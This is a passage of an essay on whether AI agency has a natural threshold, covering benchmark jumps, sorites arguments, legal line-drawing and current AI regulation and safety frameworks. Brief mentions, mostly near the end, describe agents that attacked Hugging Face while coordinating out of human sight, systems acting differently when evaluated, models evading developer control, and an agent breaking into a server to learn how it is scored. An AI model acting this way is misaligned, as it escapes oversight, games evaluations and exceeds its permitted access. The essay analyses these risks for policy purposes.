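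The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives a very different impression. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, put the best model at about 0.5% in the revised version of its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% with different software around it.

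What a model can remember between moves depends on the software it runs in, called the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings.

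| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Other models have also done better with a different setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two changes, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The 99.95% figure is the vendor's own claim, but if it is roughly right, much of the ability existed before Astra.

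The harness explains only part of the leap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news stories often compared, came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large difference. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do.

A benchmark score can jump while general ability rises steadily, because the score changes only while models can solve some of the tasks but not all. If ARC Prize's games are similar in difficulty to one another, steadily improving models will go quickly from failing most of them to solving most of them. This fits ARC Prize's report that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few moves as a person. But an index that combines many benchmarks could rise smoothly even if one ability jumped.

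The index may grow less steadily once unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the growth rate otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's internal models make a general acceleration more plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the wider assessment behind METR's finding.

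Calling any of these curves steady or abrupt raises a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit represents an equal increase. Without such a scale, we can make an abrupt curve look steady, or a steady one abrupt, by stretching or compressing parts of the vertical axis. The models stay in the same order, but the gap that was supposed to provide a threshold can disappear.

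### Steep curves as warnings

A steep curve can still be a useful warning, because some harms are all or nothing. Schaeffer and his colleagues were right that all-or-nothing scoring can make progress look sudden, but a model that rents a server and then fails the identity check hasn't copied itself. If a model's reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9% on a 500-step attack, the danger goes from slight to serious without any abrupt change inside the model.

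Whole-task success rates give poor advance warning of agentic capability, however. At 99% reliability per step, a company would expect only about one success in 150 attempts and might conclude that the model couldn't do the task at all. Testers would get earlier warning by scoring each stage separately and recording how often the model recovers from a mistake.

The warning point also depends on the chosen task, acceptable failure rate and software. For a 500-step task, the chance of success reaches 50% when reliability per step is 99.86%, and 80% when it is 99.96%. For a 50-step task, 98.6% is enough to reach 50%. A harness that catches errors or preserves the model's reasoning can suddenly move the model past any of these points without further training. A company can therefore use a steep curve to decide which task to watch and roughly when to worry, but only after someone has made these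 choices. Companies' capability thresholds depend on similar choices. These thresholds do not establish a general point at which a model becomes an agent.

### Competence or agency

Most of these measures track performance, and it isn't clear that they track agency. Levine describes the time horizon as a behavioural measure of agency. But METR says that it measures task difficulty, not how long a system can act on its own, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Testers also supply the goal, with clear instructions and a definite criterion of success. A long horizon shows that a model can reach goals of this sort, but not that it would pursue any goal without being asked.

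The horizon does partly measure planning. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Such a task requires decisions that depend on one another, which is close to what Dung means by planning.

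ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing agency, since players have to explore and work out the goal. Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying everything. But the designers fixed each game's goal in advance, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are much more closed than the real world. Working out a goal that someone else has set is impressive, but it is different from having a goal of one's own or returning to a project after an interruption.

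The best measure of agency may come from how systems recover from mistakes. To repair a mistake, a system has to compare what happened with its goal and then do something different, as the language model does when someone alters its editing command. Researchers could introduce the same faults into the same tasks for successive models and plot how often each model recovers. They would also need the measures of goal-directedness that compare what a system does with what it is able to do, since a model that gives up may lack either skill or persistence. A sudden rise in the recovery rate would be better evidence of a natural threshold for agency than a sudden rise in the number of games a model can win.

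## The sorites argument and how law draws lines on a continuum

If researchers look for a natural threshold of agency and find only small differences between one system and the next, they might be tempted to conclude that nobody can draw a line at all. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so apparently no number of grains makes a heap.

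### From a person to a thermostat

Imagine a row of systems numbered from 0 to 1,000. System 0 is an adult human and system 1,000 is a room thermostat. Each system is almost exactly like the one before it, but it looks slightly less far ahead, say, or has one fewer way of correcting a mistake. The argument goes:

1. System 0 is an agent.
2. If system 0 is an agent, so is system 1.
3. If system 1 is an agent, so is system 2.
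4. The same holds for every later step, up to system 1,000.
5. Therefore the thermostat is an agent.

We can also start from the thermostat, which isn't an agent. No tiny improvement turns a non-agent into an agent, so the human isn't an agent either. A critic who uses the first argument to show that graded agency must include thermostats therefore has equally good grounds for excluding people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such a paradox. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. Anyone who accepts Russell and Norvig's broad definition calls the thermostat an agent, so for them the word is true of the last case too and there is no paradox. Enactivists could deny that every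 step is small, because somewhere along the row the systems stop producing themselves, though self-maintenance could also fade gradually.

The first condition causes more trouble. Two people who can't decide whether a man is bald agree that the answer depends on his hair. Disagreements about *E. coli* are mostly about whether to order systems by self-maintenance or by flexible pursuit of a target. A theory of vagueness can't settle that, and is useful only once people have agreed on an ordering.

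### What blocks the argument

Mahtani (2018) explains in *Vagueness* that in a sorites argument, an absurd conclusion follows from an obvious truth and the claim that a word has no sharp boundary. Theories of vagueness differ over what is wrong with the argument.

Epistemicists think vague words have sharp boundaries, but nobody can know where they are. On this view, one of the 1,000 steps is false. Perhaps system 412 is an agent and system 413 isn't. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, although we could never know all the facts about usage or how they combine. Even defenders of this view admit that it's hard to believe. If it is right, the line between agents and non-agents depends on how people use the word "agent", so a regulator would have little reason to attach duties to it even if someone could find it.

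Supervaluationists think usage leaves the boundary open, so several ways of drawing it are acceptable. A statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose the last agent could be any system from 300 to 700, which allows 401 acceptable lines. "System 200 is an agent" is true on every line and "system 800 is an agent" is false on every line, but whether system 500 is an agent depends on the line. The step from 500 to 501 fails on only one of the 401 lines, so it looks safe. But on every line some step fails, so the claim that all the steps hold is false. This theory also has a drawback, because "there is a last agent in the row" comes out true although no particular system is definitely the last.

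On a third view, truth itself comes in degrees. Let "system *i* is an agent" be true to degree 1 − *i*/1,000, so that it is wholly true of the human and wholly false of the thermostat. In a logic due to Jan Łukasiewicz, when B is less true than A, the statement "if A, then B" has the degree

1 − (degree of A − degree of B)

Each step in the row is then true to degree 0.999. We hardly notice a shortfall of 0.001, but 1,000 such shortfalls add up to 1.

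A degree of agency isn't the same as a degree of truth, so someone who thinks agency is graded needn't accept a theory on which truth comes in degrees. A man who is 2.1 metres tall is taller than one who is 2 metres tall, yet it is wholly true of both that they are tall. Degrees of truth on a single scale also fit badly with a profile that gives agency several scores. Critics of degree theories give the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where it may be that neither is redder than the other.

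All three theories preserve the difference between the human and the thermostat, and none lets us infer "there is no difference" from "there is no sharp boundary". Someone who instead accepts the paradox and concludes that "agent" is incoherent or applies to nothing would have to conclude the same about "bald", "tall" and "old", so this is not a special objection to agency.

The theories don't determine where to draw a line, though. The edges of the borderline region are also a problem for them, because the last clear agent seems no easier to find than the last agent. Legislators and judges still have to decide such cases.

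### Rules and standards

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott applies the sorites paradox to tyres in *Law and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose driving on bald tyres counts as careless. A new tyre isn't bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so apparently no tyre is ever bald and nobody can break the law in this way.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by specifying a tread depth. That makes the law a bright-line rule, like England's age of majority, which makes a person a legal adult at 18 regardless of maturity. Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, analyses such rules as generalisations that officials treat as binding even where the reason behind them doesn't apply. A rule therefore applies to some cases it shouldn't and leaves out others it should cover. DeCew, reviewing the book, mentions a ban on drinking under the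 age of 21, which leaves out people over 21 who can't drink responsibly. Schauer doesn't consider such a rule defective. Rules also settle who decides. If a bartender could serve any teenager who seemed sensible, the legislature would have left the decision to the bartender.

A standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care, leaves more to the judgment of the person who applies it than a precise rule does. Endicott compares a speed limit with a ban on careless driving. Legislators need both, because no single measurement can cover all the ways people drive dangerously. Someone who drives below the limit in thick fog may still be careless. Standards are vague, and Endicott thinks a theory of careless driving would be defective if it let one molecule of rubber on a tyre decide whether a driver was careless.

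*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by cost. Legislators work out a rule's content before people act, which is usually expensive. They leave a standard's content to be worked out afterwards, which makes it more expensive for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 to apply. The rule costs $900,000 more at the start and saves $900 a case, so it becomes cheaper after 1,000 cases. For something that happens only a few times a year, the standard may be the better choice.

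Shiffrin (2010) defends standards for a different reason. She thinks their lack of clarity can be a virtue, because it makes citizens think about what they owe one another. This argument works better for a driver deciding how much room to give a cyclist than for a company with a financial interest in concluding that it owes very little.

A law can also be too vague. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the US Supreme Court said in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) that a law must give ordinary people fair warning and give officials standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The court still upheld a ban on any "noise or diversion" that disrupted a school, because the city was protecting the order that teaching requires.

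A court's task in borderline cases depends partly on which theory of vagueness is right. If epistemicists are right, there is always a correct answer, even if no judge can know it. If the law is indeterminate, the judge has to choose, and the losing side may bear a liability that didn't clearly exist when it acted. Courts can reduce this problem by applying vague criminal laws only in clear cases, though the line between clear and unclear cases is also vague.

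Endicott argues in his book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that the law itself is vague, not just its language. A later chapter with the same main title, *Vagueness in Law* (2016), attributes the difficulty to the fact that the things the law deals with vary continuously. If that's right, better drafting can't remove the problem. A minimum tread depth makes it clear which tyres are legal, but a tyre just above the limit is still almost as dangerous as one just below it.

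### Factors, presumptions and tiers

Law can also deal with a continuum by using a list of factors. To decide whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor, courts in many countries look at who controls the work, who supplies the tools, who bears the risk of a loss, and how long the relationship lasts. No single factor is decisive. Such a list suits a property with several dimensions, but unless the law also fixes how much each factor counts, two judges can agree about every factor and still reach different verdicts.

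A rebuttable presumption is a line that evidence can override. In many legal systems, a court will presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead, unless somebody shows that she is alive. The period could have been six or eight years, but its exact length matters less than it would in a strict rule, because the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. This helps when one side knows much more than the other, as a manufacturer usually knows more about its product than a regulator.

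Lawmakers can also set tiers of duty. In Britain, ordinary shops may sell some medicines, only pharmacies may sell others, and a third group requires a prescription. The more dangerous a medicine is, the more the seller has to do. Tiers make each jump smaller. If a single line imposes a burden of 100, five equal tiers add 20 at each step, but they also create five boundaries to argue about instead of one.

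### Where the costs put the line

A regulator still has to decide where the burdens should begin. Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous system costs nine times as much as restricting a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, and count the cost of restricting a harmless system as 1. If a restriction prevents the harm completely, the expected costs are

restrict: (1 − p) × 1

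leave alone: p × 9

If missing a dangerous system is nine times as harmful as burdening a harmless one, restricting a system does less expected harm than leaving it alone when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous. A regulator should therefore intervene once *p* exceeds 10%, even though a system at that threshold is much more likely to be harmless than dangerous. In general, if missing a dangerous system is *r* times as harmful as burdening a harmless one, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*).

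| Cost of missing a dangerous system, relative to burdening a harmless one | Intervene above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

The position of the line depends on the restriction's burden and the harm it prevents, not on the nature of agency. If a lighter safeguard halved the burden, the line would fall from 10% to about 5%. If the restriction prevented only half the harm, the line would rise to about 18%. The systems would be the same in each case. Agency matters only as evidence of danger, for example if systems that plan further ahead are more likely to be dangerous.

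People can still disagree about the values to use in the calculation. A company and a person living near its data centre may put very different values on *r*, and perhaps nobody has good evidence about *p*.

### Whether life has a threshold

Biologists have a similar argument about life. Malaterre (2024), in *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, points to entities that are hard to classify. Some giant viruses have larger and more complex genomes than the smallest bacteria but can't make all the components they need to replicate. Some bacteria that live inside other organisms have lost so many functions that biologists question whether they are alive.

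He proposes scoring each entity on several abilities, with simple molecules such as carbon dioxide at 0 and well-studied bacteria such as *E. coli* at 1. One ability is staying separate from the surroundings, on which a fixed mineral compartment would score low, a fragile bubble of fatty acids somewhat higher, and a membrane with specialised transporters higher still. A sharp threshold might exist between the known cases, but each newly discovered intermediate leaves less room for it.

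Malaterre thinks scientists may draw the line in different places for different purposes. Chemists trying to create life in a laboratory don't want to overlook a minimal form of it, and they can repeat the experiment to rule out a false alarm. Scientists searching for life on other planets worry more about announcing life where there is none, so they look for traces that only a sophisticated organism could leave. As in the calculation about dangerous systems, the worse mistake determines how much evidence to require.

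Malaterre answers the charge of relativism by arguing that an entity's degree of life remains an objective fact, as does whether it falls above or below a given line. His proposed method supports this claim less well. It estimates an entity's abilities by counting how often scientific articles about it discuss them, but biologists may write about a virus's genes mainly because the virus makes people ill. An overall degree of life also requires someone to average the separate scores, which raises the familiar problem of how to weight them.

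The parallel with agency is also imperfect. *E. coli* marks the clearly living end of Malaterre's scale, but people disagree about whether it is an agent at all. People can use their purpose to decide where to draw a line on an agreed scale, but for agency they also have to choose the scale.

A law's purpose can decide what a word in it covers. Endicott discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case from 1951 about a man who pulled a chicken coop on iron wheels along a road. An Act of Parliament required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres, which protect the road surface. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court sent the case back with instructions to convict. The reason to count the coop as a "vehicle" was that iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry. The same coop might not count as a vehicle under a law about driving licences.

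### Arbitrary, avoidable and out of date

When a legislature chooses a line, only its exact position is arbitrary. Nothing important happens to most people on their eighteenth birthday, and a legislature that set an age limit at 18 could reasonably have chosen 17 or 19, but not 5 or 50. If the line is in about the right place, mistakes close to it also do little harm overall. With the 10% line, restricting a system that has an 11% chance of being dangerous has an expected loss of 0.89, compared with 0.99 for leaving it alone. At 50%, the expected losses are 0.5 and 4.5. The line can still be unfair, because two companies with nearly identical products may face very different burdens. Tiers would reduce that unfairness, and a presumption would give the more heavily burdened company a chance to argue its case.

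A published line also lets people stop just short of it. Under a version of England's window tax introduced in 1747, owners paid nothing for their windows if a house had nine, but paid for every window if it had ten. Many owners made do with nine, and further tiers at fifteen and twenty gave others a reason to have only fourteen or nineteen.

Staying just below a threshold isn't always a problem. A driver who slows down to just under the speed limit serves the law's purpose, because speed is itself part of the danger. The window tax used windows only as a proxy for wealth, so owners who bricked them up lowered their tax without becoming any less wealthy. A designer who keeps a system just below a threshold may have made it safer, or may only have changed the measurement. That is a reason to measure the danger as directly as possible and to back up a precise rule with a standard, as a ban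 on careless driving backs up a speed limit.

Lines also go out of date. Suppose one in ten systems that score 70 on some test is dangerous, so a regulator puts the line at 70. Two years later, one in ten systems that score 60 is dangerous because better tools are available. The line should move to 60, although the costs and the 10% risk threshold haven't changed. A legislature could put the acceptable risk in the statute and let an agency update the cutoff score, as long as it gave companies enough notice to adapt.

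A standard such as "reasonable care" may need less updating because it can cover devices that nobody had invented when the courts adopted the phrase. It's less clear that vagueness is the reason. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, discusses the philosopher Roy Sorensen's objection that people confuse vagueness with generality, or covering many different cases. "Any machine" is general enough to cover future inventions without being especially vague. Lanius disagrees with Sorensen's conclusion that vagueness has no function in law, and begins with the phrase "with all deliberate speed" in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which the US Supreme Court presumably chose because it was vague. Sorensen's distinction is still useful for drafting rules about new technology, because a law can apply to a wide range of systems, including ones that don't exist yet, and still state precisely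 what their makers have to do.

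## The lines now used for AI in law and in company safety frameworks

The European Union's AI Act starts with a general definition and sets out precise duties later. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, but doesn't have to. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

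The Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sounds like graded agency, but the Act sets no minimum level. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs only some independence from human involvement. A program that needs a person to enter data still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

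### Which words exclude the thermostat

An electronic thermostat meets almost all of this definition. It is a machine, it switches the heating on without anyone's help, its objective is the setpoint, and its output warms the room. It doesn't learn, but the definition doesn't require learning.

The word "infers" in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes a thermostat. Recital 12 says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the Commission calls the capacity to infer an indispensable condition. A thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "on below 20 degrees".

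A thermostat that learns when people come home is harder to classify. The Commission counts as AI those systems that use machine learning to estimate energy consumption from meters, weather forecasts and people's behaviour, but it excludes predictions based on very simple statistics, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A thermostat that starts heating at the household's average arrival time would probably be excluded, while one that uses a neural network to find patterns in the arrivals would count as AI, even if both switched the boiler on at the same minute most days.

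The definition separates game-playing programs in the same way. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches ahead and evaluates positions by predefined rules, because it doesn't learn from data. The frozen Go player is an AI system because its developers trained it, and the guidelines allow the inference to happen during development. A test of predictive payoff could easily treat both programs as agents, since both play to win. The guidelines aren't entirely consistent here, because elsewhere they list search methods among the techniques that make something AI. They also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, though long use is little evidence of how much harm a system could do.

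Wrongly classifying something as an AI system does little damage, because the classification triggers few duties by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Most duties depend on further facts, such as whether a system screens job applicants or talks to the public. Wrongly excluding a system is more serious, because the Act's rules on AI systems then don't apply to it, no matter how people use it.

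### What the Commission says about agents

In November 2025, the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition might not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, 2025). The Commission has since published an answer, which ECIJA reported in May (*European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026).

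The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the law neither defines agents nor treats them as a separate category, but that its existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Commission also says people broadly agree that an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment and act on the result. A thermostat can do that too, but no duty depends on the description. The Commission calls its views preliminary. Conventus Law adds that the Commission considered putting agentic concepts into the Act through the digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, but decided against it.

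Companies' own definitions wouldn't have helped much, because they differ. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic counts a system as an agent only if a language model directs its own process and use of tools. If developers fix the order of the steps in an insurance claim and a language model completes each one without supervision, the system is an agent by OpenAI's definition but probably not by Anthropic's.

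The European Commission (2026) gave rules of thumb for agents in its July guidelines on the transparency rules in Article 50. The article covers an agent if it can interact with the person instructing it or with other people, for example by making bookings or negotiating contracts. The provider must design the agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell whether the agent will interact with people, the agent must make these disclosures wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Coding agents that interact with people are covered, but a route planner that answers a single request is not. Karnofsky drew a similar distinction between Google Maps and an agent.

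The duty therefore depends on contact with people. That makes sense as a guard against deception, though Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that those most responsible for fraud are the least likely to label anything. But it doesn't address the danger of agents cooperating out of people's sight, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were writing to one another.

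### Compute and revenue

For the most capable models, legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts it just above the EU's line and at about an eighth of California's.

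| Law | What it measures | What follows | Does agency play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Not in the presumption, but it can in a decision by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Any such developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; the larger ones must also publish and follow a safety framework | Not in the threshold, but it does in the definition of catastrophic risk |
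| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same two figures | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Much as in California |

The EU's compute threshold is a rebuttable presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Act sets no numerical threshold for autonomy or tool use, so the EU combines a rule about compute with a standard that includes degrees of agency. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models and fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

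California uses a compute threshold to determine which developers must look for catastrophic risks, and some of those risks involve agency. A large developer must address, for example, the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades the control of its developer or user.

This seems a sensible division of labour, but compute is a crude guide to agency. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another, with the same training compute. A law based only on training operations can't account for what tools and memory add. Revenue has even less to do with agency. Two companies could release equally capable models, and the one with $400 million in revenue would escape some of the duties of the one with $600 million. It makes sense to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but doing so doesn't make their models safer.

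### What companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could expand existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

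In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Chan and colleagues would call this last condition underspecification, so the Critical threshold includes a degree of agency, but only as part of one dangerous ability. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, so even a chatbot that only answered questions could qualify.

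ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice enough to meet the High threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stricter protections.

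Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closer to agency. Under the policy in force in early 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 that February, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to establish that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding.

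The survey question was the right one, because it covered what the model could do with better software around it as well as what it could already do. The staff also knew the job. But they worked for the company whose product they were judging, and another 16 people might have answered differently. Outsiders can be unable to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold describes the danger closely.

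### Scoring intention

None of these lines uses a degree of agency as such. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose one that would. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, drawn from the ways that courts and philosophers infer intention from behaviour:

- Purpose is orientation towards a stable objective.
- Foresight is anticipation of later consequences.
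- Volition is action that the system initiates, beyond following prompts.
- Temporal commitment is persistence over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence is consistency between means, ends and explanations.

The overall score is the plain average,

FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

and it determines a level. The lines fall at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6, which gives five levels from IL0 to IL4. At low levels, ordinary monitoring is enough. Moderate levels call for measures such as approval checkpoints and logs, while high ones may require mandatory human approval for important actions. Chiappetta and Mahari ascribe neither consciousness nor moral agency to the systems, and think that developers should keep most of them at a level such as IL1 or IL2.

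Their only worked case is a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, proposing and revising clauses without being asked. It scores about 3.0, the threshold for IL3, so losing one point on any dimension would lower it to 2.8, which is IL2. The danger they describe, that a clause harms the client without anyone noticing, would hardly change.

The average causes a bigger problem, as some invented scores show.

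| System | P | F | V | T | C | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | IL0 |
| Persistent system with no foresight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | IL2 |
| Careful planner that mostly waits for instructions | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | IL3 |

The test handles the thermostat correctly, since a thermostat can score above zero without incurring any special duty. But a system that starts tasks by itself, never gives up and can't foresee the consequences scores a level below a careful planner. Chiappetta and Mahari recognise this combination, and sensibly suggest restricting how long such a system can run and which tools it can use on its own initiative. The system's level alone wouldn't prompt those restrictions.

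Nobody has yet validated the test. Chiappetta and Mahari describe it as a proposal and have not yet shown that different raters would give a system the same score. They also warn that systems may behave differently under evaluation than in use. A company that wanted less oversight would have a reason to prefer a system that seemed passive during testing. But a developer who lowered the score by removing a system's long-term memory might really have made it safer.

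### Rules for what an agent may do

Official frameworks for agents mostly don't use scores. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access to data in advance, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for agents the following month, whose subjects include security and identity. Neither sets a level of agency at which duties begin. China's cyberspace regulator has also issued rules for "intelligent agents", according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

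The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, goes further for agents that shop. It isn't yet law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing human intervention (William Fry, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

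Even a thermostat might qualify as an automated system under that wording if it also monitored the oil tank and ordered a delivery whenever the level fell below a quarter, because it would then be concluding contracts for its owner by a fixed rule. It would still fall outside the AI Act's definition because it infers nothing. The Go player is an AI system but wouldn't be an automated system, because winning a game has no legal effect on anyone. These are the right results for a law meant to protect buyers.

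The proposal also requires the consumer to set the software's autonomy on first use by choosing whether to confirm every contract, only certain ones, or none. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) mentions a maximum price and time limits as possible criteria. But if the provider earns a commission on a purchase or has another conflict of interest, the software must disclose this and ask her to confirm the purchase, whatever she chose. William Fry notes that a shop's own assistant might then never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without asking.

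Britain's regulators also start from what the agent does. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority is most concerned about agents that move money or arrange loans rather than only give information. Whether a business needs authorisation depends on such activities, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, so the degree of autonomy affects the controls but not whether the law applies. Consumers also seem to care about the difference between giving information and acting. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

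One agent can fall under several of these rules at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts deployments into nine categories and matches the concrete actions in each to the laws they trigger. This list shows a company which action to remove if it wants to avoid a duty, though the company may find a single threshold easier to apply.

### Measurement, avoidance and fit

| Line | Can an outsider measure it? | How could a company stay below it? | Does it fit the danger? |
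|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, in the AI Act | Only by learning how developers built the system | Write the rules by hand or use simple statistics | Poorly |
| Training compute | Yes, with the developer's records | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Loosely, and not for tools added later |
| Revenue | Yes | Remain small | Hardly at all |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability levels | With difficulty, since the company chooses the tests and judges the results | Read uncertain evidence favourably or revise the policy | Closely, for the harms they name |
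| Functional Intentionality Test | Not reliably yet | Remove memory or initiative, or behave differently when tested | Partly, but the average hides dangerous combinations |
| Legal effects, in the Digital Fairness Act | Yes, from what the product is allowed to do | Leave the purchase to the consumer | Closely, for unwanted contracts |

Some of the lines that are easiest to measure are easier to abuse than others. A company that leaves the purchase to the consumer avoids the rules on automated contracts, but it also removes the risk that the software will buy something she doesn't want. A company that trains a small model on a large one's answers, however, may stay below 10²⁵ operations while keeping much of the large model's ability.

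Measuring what the product does also has a drawback, because it works only for harms that a legislature has already listed. The Digital Fairness Act would cover an agent that buys the wrong sofa, but not one that breaks into a server to find out how its work will be scored. Capability thresholds cover more of these unlisted harms. But the same company usually writes the threshold, runs the test and bears the cost if the model fails, so the thresholds would be more convincing if outside evaluators could repeat the tests.

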